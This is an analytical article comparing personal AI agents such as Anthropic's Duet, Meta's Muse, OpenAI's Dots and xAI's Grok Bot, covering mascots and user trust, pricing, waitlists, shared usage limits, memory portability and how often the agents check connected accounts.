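This makes little difference to a freelancer. But a studio with four employees could use Grok Bot for both individual and shared work. With Anthropic, it would need Duet for individual work and Claude Tag for shared work, on two kinds of subscription.

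The two agents differ less in how they reach other software, since both use connectors and a browser. xAI emphasises that bots can sign in to websites like a person, while Anthropic advertises its thousands of connectors. Cursor's documentation says that Grok Bot uses plugins where they exist and operates the computer directly for everything else. Once the user has signed in to a site, the bot can keep using that session. If the site ends the session or requires a human step, the bot hands the task back to the user.

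The bigger difference is what each agent can reach after signing in. Duet's browser is isolated on a separate machine, whereas Grok Bot's browser runs on the same computer as the user's files, a terminal and the logins for every other bot. This wider access gives a bot more ways to finish a job, but a successful prompt injection could also do more damage.

Grok Bot was much easier to get when Duet appeared. Duet had a waitlist for American subscribers, while xAI was already selling Grok Bot to large companies and had begun to offer its $30 plan worldwide. Duet was cheaper to start with, at about $20 a month, and had an Android app, which Grok Bot still lacked.

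## An agent without a mascot

Muse, Dots and Grok Bot all have cartoon faces, while Duet has a logo that Pearl describes as "just a scribble, like every other Anthropic product". Critics worry that a cute character makes people trust an agent before they know how well it works. If they're right, Duet's plain logo is an advantage.

### Jolly, the dots and Grok Bot's avatars

Meta launched Muse on 8 September and gave it a mascot, Jolly, later that month. Jolly is fuzzy and egg-shaped, with rosy cheeks, and users can customise it. Pearl compares it to Totoro, the furry forest spirit from the Japanese film, and to a thumb. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI越来越让人害怕，科技公司为什么突然集体开始“卖萌”？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story, a life-size Jolly danced with visitors at Meta's Connect conference. Jolly then appeared on billboards in New York and San Francisco and in television advertisements.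 Meta's online ads show it in a headband and sports clothes for exercise and in headphones for shopping.

At DevDay, OpenAI showed a cast of pink, blue, green, yellow and purple dots with names such as Iggy, Felipe and Alfred, some of them in berets, bow ties or glasses. Users can change a dot's name and appearance. Voorhees called his Puck, after the sprite in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. The characters are optional, and *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy* (Siegler, 2026) points out that a dot can also be a coloured letter O or a "Pet", a type of character from Codex. Siegler finds even the O cute. Five fuzzy dots still illustrated OpenAI's announcement of 2 December, when the company extended dots to Plus.

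SpaceXAI gives each bot in Grok Bot its own avatar rather than using a single mascot like Jolly. The avatars are built from simple shapes, with expressive eyes and accessories. Siegler thinks the dots look more like these avatars than like Muse's character. When Duet appeared in October, it was the only one of the four agents without a character.

### Clawd, the crab in Claude Code

Anthropic has a mascot but didn't use it for Duet. In 2024 an employee, Sam McAllister, used Claude to program an orange crab in the blocky style of an old video game. McAllister named it Clawd and showed it in product demonstrations. Developers liked the crab, and it became the mascot of Claude Code.

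Anthropic gives away Clawd merchandise at developer events, and fans sell their own. 凤凰网科技 found a 24-centimetre plush crab on Etsy for $148.23. But as of early October, Anthropic wasn't using Clawd in consumer marketing. *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the same Wall Street Journal story, also reports this.

Clawd, the cartoon crab in Claude Code, makes it harder to argue that Anthropic thinks mascots are too childish for serious work. Claude Code's users are mostly professional programmers, and the crab has done no apparent harm to the product's reputation. *POV*, an essay by Walker, chief creative officer of the design company Buck, counts Clawd with Muse and Dots among the characters that make AI friendlier and easier to use.

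Clawd may influence trust less than Jolly does, though. A programmer can run the code Claude Code has written and see whether it works. Someone who asks Muse for the cheapest flight usually can't tell whether it missed a cheaper one, so their trust depends more on a general impression of the agent.

### OpenAI's three reasons

According to *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (Sataua, 2026), OpenAI said its designers wanted characters that were approachable and wouldn't get in the way of work. They worked with outside partners and took some ideas from the Codex Pets. After trying abstract shapes, familiar objects and various materials, they settled on a set of shapes, colours and accessories that users can combine.

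OpenAI also gave two practical reasons: names and distinct appearances help people tell agents apart, particularly when several share a workspace, and animation shows when an agent is working.

Telling agents apart matters in Grok Bot because one account can have dozens of bots. SpaceXAI wanted people to recognise each bot in the sidebar almost without looking directly at it. Its designers tried watercolour and clay styles, which had character but too much detail for such small pictures. Simpler styles fitted the sidebar better but often made the bots look interchangeable. The final avatars share a basic construction and differ in a few controlled ways, such as their accessories.

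Duet has much less need for a mascot. Each subscriber has one agent, which works only for them, so there's no other agent to confuse it with. Most people with a personal ChatGPT plan are in the same position for now, since they can have only one dot. A distinctive dot is more useful in a company's Slack channel, where the design studio's owner might otherwise mistake a freelancer's dot for her own.

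Showing when an agent is working is useful even if there's only one. A user who has asked for a slide deck wants to know whether the agent is still building it or is stuck on a login page. SpaceXAI uses the avatar's movements to show whether a bot is idle, thinking, working, waiting, blocked or done. The company considered the usual three animated dots but decided they didn't give enough information. It found in user research that people asked for more detail mainly to reassure themselves that the bot was still on track.

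An agent can provide that reassurance without a mascot. Duet has a task list that users can follow while it works, and an entry like "two of the missing documents found" is more informative than a bouncing character. A moving avatar is easier to take in at a glance, but that mostly helps people who have many bots to check.

That leaves approachability as OpenAI's main reason that would also apply to Duet.

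### A friendly face before any finished work

One innocent use of approachability is to make a product easier to talk about. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua that it's much easier to ask people whether they have met Dots than to explain what an AI agent is. Similarly, people usually say "Roomba" rather than "autonomous robotic vacuum cleaner".

But Joseph also thinks a cute, friendly character may lead people to conclude that the agent is safe, trustworthy and easy to use before they have had much chance to judge its work. They may also treat the agent less like software and more like a companion.

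This is a particular problem for personal agents because the studio owner has to connect her inbox before the agent can do anything useful. She makes her riskiest decision on the first day, before she has seen any drafts. If a smiling character puts her at ease, she might connect the accounting program that same afternoon, though the smile is no evidence of how the agent will handle an email with hidden instructions.

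The mascots are meant partly to make people less afraid of AI. Allen Adamson, a branding consultant quoted in both accounts of the Wall Street Journal story, says that it's hard to be afraid of something cute and easier to trust something friendly. In an online poll of 1,300 consumers by Morning Consult for the newspaper, more than half agreed that AI poses an existential threat to society, and nearly 70% worried about it replacing jobs. *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety* (Lee, 2026) quotes a passage from the original article that compares the new characters to the Jolly Green Giant, who helped sell vegetables to children.

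The social technologist Sarah Saska objects that companies describe the same technology differently to different audiences. *Meta、OpenAI為AI助理添吉祥物 專家憂用戶信任度過高* (何, 2026) reports her view that investors, regulators and researchers hear about powerful systems with unsolved safety problems, while consumers see something friendly, fun and low in risk. The timing of Dots illustrates the contrast. InternetUA writes that OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had cancelled the release of its next model over safety concerns, and presented its fuzzy dots the next day. The two announcements concerned different products, so they don't contradict each other, but a customer who saw only the second would have had a much more cheerful impression.

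Still, a friendly face can't make up for a bad product for long. Joseph mentions Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office. It was friendly, but many users found it more annoying than useful because it kept interrupting them with poor suggestions. That is also the most obvious way for a proactive agent to fail. Character design probably matters most in the first days, and the agent's record should matter more after that.

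### Weak evidence on cuteness and trust

The published arguments rely more on expert opinion than on measurements of these agents. Lidia Velkova, an executive director at Clever Together Futureproof, told 何's readers about two research findings: people trust social robots more if they have babylike features, and people reveal more personal information to chatbots that interact in a humanlike way. Both findings support Joseph's argument, but 何 gives no sample or effect size for either, so readers can't tell whether the effects are large enough to matter. A robot in the same room may also affect people differently from a small picture in an app.

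A Stanford study covered by Fortune (2025) provides indirect support. The researchers found that people's trust in AI had risen even though their opinion of its competence had fallen, which suggests that trust depends on more than how well AI performs. The researchers argue that companies' design choices affect trust and suggest, for example, that developers could give chatbots a more neutral tone. However, the study examined perceptions of AI and did not test mascots.

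Creative Bloq's *From Microsoft Mico to Apple's Little Finder Guy* cites a finding that advertising campaigns with mascots are 37% more likely to increase a product's market share. The finding predates the boom in generative AI, and people may buy more of a product because they remember its name, without trusting it more. The same article asks whether a smiling face will build trust among people who already fear AI or merely cover up their anxiety.

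None of this evidence is specifically about professionals. An accountant who reads ten of an agent's drafts a day can soon judge it by those drafts instead of its face, so a mascot's influence may wear off faster at work than at home. But the accountant has to connect the inbox on the first day, before reading any drafts, and risks clients' data as well as their own.

OpenAI could test this fairly easily because it already offers dots with and without faces. It could randomly give half its new users a fuzzy character and the other half the plain O, with the same model behind both. It could then compare how many accounts people connected in the first week and how often they caught a deliberate mistake in a draft. The second measure matters more, since connecting an inbox to an agent is reasonable if the owner still reads what it writes. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

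### Jolly as a celebrity

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and is a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Sataua that the mascots are "entirely marketing" and exist to get journalists to write that Meta has given AI a cute face.

The ways Meta and its partners have used Jolly support this. Alexandr Wang posted Jolly memes on X, and The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot* (2026) reports that Meta employees promoted the character with suggestive memes. Spotify and GitHub drew their own versions of Jolly to announce that their services worked with Muse, and Reason Why's *Meta le pone cara a Muse* adds PayPal, Expedia and the events company Fever. A company announcing a new connector normally has little to show except two logos side by side, but Jolly gives it a picture that people might share.

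Zitron and Joseph can both be right. Meta may want Jolly only for publicity, and people who laughed at the memes may still feel safer when they connect their email. Joseph himself compares launching a character to launching a celebrity. Meta did not answer Sataua's questions about Jolly's design, so its reasons are less clear than OpenAI's.

Without a mascot, Duet also gives up a way to distinguish itself from its competitors. Cheryl Berman, who worked on advertisements with Ronald McDonald and Tony the Tiger, says a successful character helps a brand stand out among similar products. Personal agents are very similar. Few people could explain how Duet's approval step differs from Muse's, but it is easy to remember which agent has a furry egg as its mascot.

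### Fairplay's objection

Jolly and the dots also look like children's characters. Fairplay, an American nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of screens, criticised Meta and OpenAI on 30 September for using kids' mascots to promote AI agents.

The group had made a similar complaint about OpenAI. In December 2025, Disney agreed to let people use more than 200 of its characters in Sora, OpenAI's video platform. Fairplay (2025) said OpenAI was luring children to Sora with some of their favourite characters while claiming to prohibit them from using it.

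Muse raises much the same problem. Meta offers it to adults, but children can see Jolly on billboards and television, and a dancing toy is likely to interest a six-year-old more than a scribble would. Cartoon characters also sell products such as insurance to adults, though, and their appeal to children doesn't show that Meta wants children to use Muse. It would be more useful to know how many children try to sign up and how well Meta's age checks stop them.

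Duet largely avoids this objection. It has no character to attract children, and only paid Claude subscribers admitted from the waitlist can use it.

### How grown-up is Duet?

In Gizmodo, Pearl calls the pitch for Duet "grown-up" and jokes that the agent isn't for "adult babies". Fear (2026), in the design magazine piece *Meta's new AI avatar feels like a distraction from the bigger picture*, complains that Muse's avatar is infantilising. A consultant who shares a screen with clients might also prefer that the clients didn't see a furry avatar in the corner.

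"Grown-up" is a fair description of Duet's appearance, but it's less convincing as an account of how the four products differ. Pearl acknowledges that OpenAI also pitches Dots to professionals, and Dots has a character in a bow tie. xAI sells Grok Bot to large companies and puts a cartoon face on every bot. A company can aim an agent at office workers and still make it cute, so Duet's intended users don't fully explain its plain logo.

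Pearl also compares Duet to the Arch Deluxe, a hamburger for adults that McDonald's launched in 1996 and one of the company's most expensive failures. The joke is a reasonable warning, because adults don't necessarily want the serious version of a product. But customers could see that the Arch Deluxe was still a hamburger. Duet's users are choosing software for their work and are more likely to care whether it finds the unpaid invoice.

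Pearl gives Anthropic some credit for not trying to overcome people's "healthy distrust" of AI with "big, babydoll eyes". Leaving out a mascot removes one possible source of unearned trust, but Duet can still seem human in other ways that may invite it. The name suggests a partner, and Anthropic's phrase "a partner you can trust" makes this explicit. Users can also talk to Duet aloud and message it like a teammate. This is the kind of humanlike interaction Velkova discussed in chatbots, and it encourages people to reveal more about themselves. The studio owner might tell Duet on a walk that a client is close to bankruptcy, something she would never type into a form.

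Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained why Duet has no character. It may have wanted to look serious to business owners, or it may have just kept the style of its other products without making any decision about trust. Duet also may not have needed a mascot yet. Jolly is useful on billboards and in television advertisements, but Anthropic had little reason to advertise a research preview that most people couldn't join. Pearl allows for this possibility, writing that Duet isn't cute, "not yet, anyway". Muse didn't have Jolly on its first day either, and Anthropic already has a popular crab.

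## Selling Duet to people who already pay for Claude

Anthropic offered Duet first to its existing customers. Pro and Max, Anthropic's paid plans for individuals, include Duet at no extra charge during the research preview. There is no free version, and companies on the Team and Enterprise plans can't use it yet.

### Prices and the waitlist

Anthropic charges $20 a month for Pro in the United States, or less with annual billing. Max costs $100 a month for five times as much use (Anthropic, *What is the Max plan?*), so heavy users get no volume discount. Above Max, Anthropic now also offers Ultra, with ten times Pro's weekly allowance. Anthropic says the Duet offer covers Pro and Max and doesn't mention Ultra, though excluding the customers who pay the most would be odd.

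A paid plan only gets an American subscriber onto the waitlist. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic sends invitations in waves. Some people got in within days, including a programmer who wrote about Duet on 29 October in fig.blue's *Duet is the future of chatbot interaction* (2026). Anyone who subscribes just to try Duet could pay for several months before being invited.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have widened access to Duet by early December. Between 12 November and 2 December, it announced a tool that reviews programmers' code, a way to turn Claude's creations into desktop apps and several services for large companies, but it didn't announce Duet for any new plans or countries. It also doesn't seem to have said how many people it has admitted.

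Six weeks is short for a preview. Anthropic opened Claude Cowork to Max subscribers on 12 January and made it generally available on 9 April, 87 days later. At the same pace, Duet would leave its preview in mid-January 2027. Duet could easily take longer, because it needs a cloud computer and starts work unprompted, while Cowork began as a program that ran on the user's computer and acted only when instructed.

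### What a subscriber brings along

Anthropic promises subscribers that the memory, skills and apps they have set up in Claude will be available in Duet from the first message. In August it had already combined the memories of its chatbot and Cowork, so that each could use information saved by the other. iClarified's *Anthropic Unifies Claude Memory Across Chat and Cowork* (2026) gives examples of what Claude remembers, such as the status of a project, recurring priorities and how particular people like their updates written.

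Suppose the design studio's owner has used Claude for a year to write proposals. Claude's memory covers her main clients, including one who hates long emails. She has saved a skill that sets out how the studio prices a job, and has connected Gmail and QuickBooks. If she tried another company's agent, she would have to connect both apps again and explain the clients and the pricing. With Duet she can skip most of this, so its first morning brief has a fair chance of being useful.

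The fig.blue writer noticed the same advantage with connectors. Duet defaulted to the ones Claude already had and never asked for a login. The writer had seriously tried Muse and Dots, but Duet was the first such agent they found more useful than tedious. This is one enthusiastic user's account after about a week, and the writer also reported glitches, such as running tasks that didn't appear on the screen.

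The head start Duet gets from Claude's memory depends on what the subscriber has used Claude for. Someone who mostly asked about recipes will have told Claude little that helps Duet with invoices. By default, Claude also keeps topics such as health and beliefs out of its memory. This protects privacy, but it means Duet may not know, for example, that a user is busy every Tuesday morning because of a medical appointment.

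Outdated memories can also mislead an agent. If Claude noted in spring that a client had paused a project that has since restarted, Duet might treat the client's emails as unimportant. The owner would probably spot the mistake in a chatbot's answer about that client, but she can't spot it in a morning brief that leaves the client out. Claude's settings list what it remembers, and users can correct or delete any item. It would make sense to read through the list before letting Duet rely on it.

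### How hard it is to leave

Memory and skills make Duet easy to start using and harder to give up, but Anthropic has made some of them portable. Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* reports that users can export what Claude has saved about them to other AI services. Anthropic also turned skills into an open standard in December 2025, so that they work on other companies' platforms. The studio could move its pricing instructions to a rival that supports the standard.

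People can export their memories from Claude and import saved memories from ChatGPT and Gemini, so switching in either direction doesn't mean starting with a blank memory. This weakens lock-in and makes it easier for Anthropic to win customers from its competitors.

The owner's knowledge of Duet is harder to move. After half a year she knows that it writes good reminders but misjudges one client's sarcasm, so she reads drafts to that client twice and skims the rest. With a new agent she would have to read everything carefully again until she knew where it tended to go wrong, even if she had exported all her data from Duet.

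### A partly defensive launch

Shao suggested in Fortune that the launch may have been partly defensive, a way to keep subscribers from switching to a rival's assistant, and the way Anthropic sold Duet fits that. Anthropic didn't offer a free trial or let new customers pay and start the same day, as a company that mainly wanted new customers probably would have. The features it advertised, such as existing memory and connections, are most useful to people who already use Claude. Anthropic also had good reason to worry about losing subscribers, because Muse was free, already had millions of users, and could be tried without cancelling Claude.

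Shao is about right to say "partly", though, because Duet can also bring in new revenue from people who use Claude for free. Free users have had memory since March, so one who upgrades for Duet would have some of the same head start as the studio owner.

The waitlist works against the defensive aim, because Duet can help Anthropic keep customers only once they have access to it. A subscriber who is still waiting in December can use Muse for free or get a dot with the $20 ChatGPT plan, and the rival's agent will learn about her clients while she waits. By the time her invitation arrives, Duet may have to catch up on what that agent already knows.

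### One allowance for chats and background checks

Duet costs subscribers nothing extra, but it shares its usage limits with the rest of Claude. Its background checks count towards those limits even when the user hasn't sent a message all day.

Pro and Max both have a five-hour usage limit and a weekly one. Max also has a separate weekly limit for Claude Fable, which doesn't affect Duet because Duet runs on Opus 5.5. EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026) explains that harder tasks take more model turns and more processing, which leaves less of the subscriber's limit for routine work. If the studio owner asks Duet to build a sales dashboard on Monday, she may have less left for writing proposals on Thursday.

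This is why Duet checks connected accounts only every few hours. If it checked every three hours, for example, it would make 8 checks a day, while an agent that checked every five minutes would make 288. If every check used the same amount of the allowance, the second agent would use 36 times as much.

Whether that matters depends on how much each check uses, which Anthropic doesn't seem to have published. If the 8 checks took 2% of a Pro subscriber's daily allowance, 288 would take 72%, leaving so little for anything else that Duet would be almost unusable. Max has five times the allowance, so 288 checks would take 14.4%, which might be tolerable.

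The real difference is probably smaller than 36 times, because an agent that checked the inbox five minutes ago has less new mail to read. There would still be a difference, since the model has to load its instructions and some of its memory at each check, even if the inbox is empty.

Anthropic might be able to have Duet check for new messages more often without using much more of the allowance. A small, cheap model could screen each message and run Opus 5.5 only on those that seem important. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released two weeks before Duet for high-volume tasks where cost matters, would be suitable. The drawback is that the smaller model would then be judging what matters, which is the ability Anthropic advertises most.

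### When the allowance runs out

A chatbot user who reaches a limit finds out immediately because Claude stops answering. A Duet user could spend her weekly allowance on a big presentation without realising that her inbox checks also depend on it. Pro subscribers can buy usage credits to keep going past their limits. Without credits, Duet would presumably have to stop checking her inbox until the allowance reset, which could take days, and she might assume that it had found nothing that needed her attention.

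Anthropic could prevent this by reserving a small part of the allowance for background checks, but it doesn't seem to have said whether Duet does so. A separate allowance, like the one xAI gives Grok Bot, would also work. Anthropic has done this with its design tool, which in mid-2026 had its own weekly limits alongside those for chat, according to its *Claude Design subscription usage and pricing*.

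Sharing the limits benefits Anthropic. However much Duet does in the background, subscribers can't use more than their plan allows without paying for credits. Those who keep running out also have a reason to move from Pro to Max, which brings in another $80 a month. Anthropic hasn't said it wants Duet to encourage upgrades, but it probably will, because it uses the allowance even while subscribers sleep.

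Even with the limits, Duet costs Anthropic money to run. Many subscribers probably don't use their full allowance in most weeks, and Anthropic doesn't have to provide computing power for what they leave unused. Duet can use some of that unused allowance, so its cost to Anthropic depends mostly on how many light users start using Claude through Duet every few hours without typing anything.

### "Always-on" at intervals

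The publication Every called Duet "always-on" in a headline. The Stochastic Parrot's *Every's "Always-on" Claude Duet Label Meets a Metered Every-Few-Hours Interval* (2026), an AI-written comparison of 15 outlets' coverage, points out that five of them reported checks only every few hours and four reported that the checks used up a limited allowance. None of the 15 mentioned the label, the interval and the allowance in one passage, and a reader who saw only Every's headline could easily have expected constant monitoring.

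The label fairly describes how Duet keeps working on a task after the user closes the laptop, but it's misleading if it suggests that Duet notices things as they happen.

If Duet checks every three hours, a message that arrives at a random time waits an hour and a half on average. Suppose Duet checks at nine and at noon, and at ten past nine a new client emails the design studio about a rush job, wanting an answer by eleven. Duet finds the email at noon, by which time the client may have hired someone else. Duet would also never see a slot that opened in a shared calendar at half past nine if a colleague took it at ten.

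The owner's phone still shows new emails as they arrive, so a late check by Duet does no harm as long as she looks at them. But Anthropic sells Duet as a way to stop watching the inbox, and the more she relies on it, the more harm the gaps between checks can do. For urgent messages, she would do better to keep ordinary notifications on for emails from a few important clients.

The gaps between checks don't affect the morning brief, which needs only one check at the right time. But Muse's half-hourly checks are better suited to work where people expect a reply within the hour.

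### Firms with more than one employee

Anthropic built Duet for small business owners but sells it only on plans for individuals. That works for a freelancer, but a firm with six employees is more likely to want Team, which lets colleagues share projects, puts everyone on one bill and lets an administrator control which connectors employees may use. According to Anthropic, Pro, Max and Ultra include none of these features.

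If the café owner's company already has a Team plan, she has to buy a separate Pro or Max subscription to join Duet's waitlist. She would probably also lose much of the head start, because her work memory and connections are in the Team account. She could try to move some of the memory over, but she would have to reconnect the company's apps.

Anthropic doesn't train its models on Team customers' data by default, but users on individual plans have to opt out. If an owner connected the company inbox to a personal account and forgot to opt out, Anthropic could train on material that the Team plan would have excluded. If several employees did the same, the company would have no central way to see which accounts they had connected.

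Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained why Team and Enterprise customers have to wait for Duet. The history of Cowork suggests that administrators' controls take time. Individuals got Cowork in January, and Anthropic added ways for companies to manage its plugins in February and detailed controls over employees' access in April. But *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced on 23 October that the merger of Cowork and chat had reached Enterprise, only about five weeks after individuals began to get it. Duet has already taken longer than that. It acts through employees' email accounts, so companies have more to sort out before they can switch it on for everyone.

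For now, then, Duet suits the owner of a one-person business much better than the owner of a café chain in Anthropic's own demonstration.

### Computing capacity and the later price

Anthropic acknowledged in April that rapid growth had strained its infrastructure and made Claude slower and less reliable. Shao writes that computing capacity could affect how quickly Anthropic admits people to Duet, but notes that the company hasn't linked the waitlist to a shortage.

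Anthropic could plausibly run short of capacity. It has a standard message for times when demand is too high, which asks users to try again soon, and it says such problems usually pass as demand shifts during the day. Duet could retry its background checks after a few minutes, or Anthropic could move them to quieter hours, since nobody is waiting for them at an exact time. Morning briefs are less flexible because most people on the same coast want theirs before work.

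But Anthropic would have had reason to start small even with plenty of computing power, because it wanted to learn from early users and was still testing parts of the login system. The April statement is some evidence of a shortage, but it came six months before the launch and was about Claude as a whole.

The price after the research preview is just as uncertain, because Anthropic says only that Duet comes with Pro and Max during the preview. It could then leave the offer unchanged, restrict Duet to Max or charge for it separately. Anthropic has already treated one product differently from the rest of Claude by giving its design tool separate limits.

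Subscribers are building habits around an agent without knowing what it will cost them. By the time Anthropic sets a price, those who use Duet daily will find it inconvenient to leave, and some would pay more to keep it. But they could still switch to Muse or Dots, which limits how much Anthropic can charge. A freelancer might pay another $10 a month to avoid training a new agent, but the extra $80 for Max would cover four months of ChatGPT Plus.
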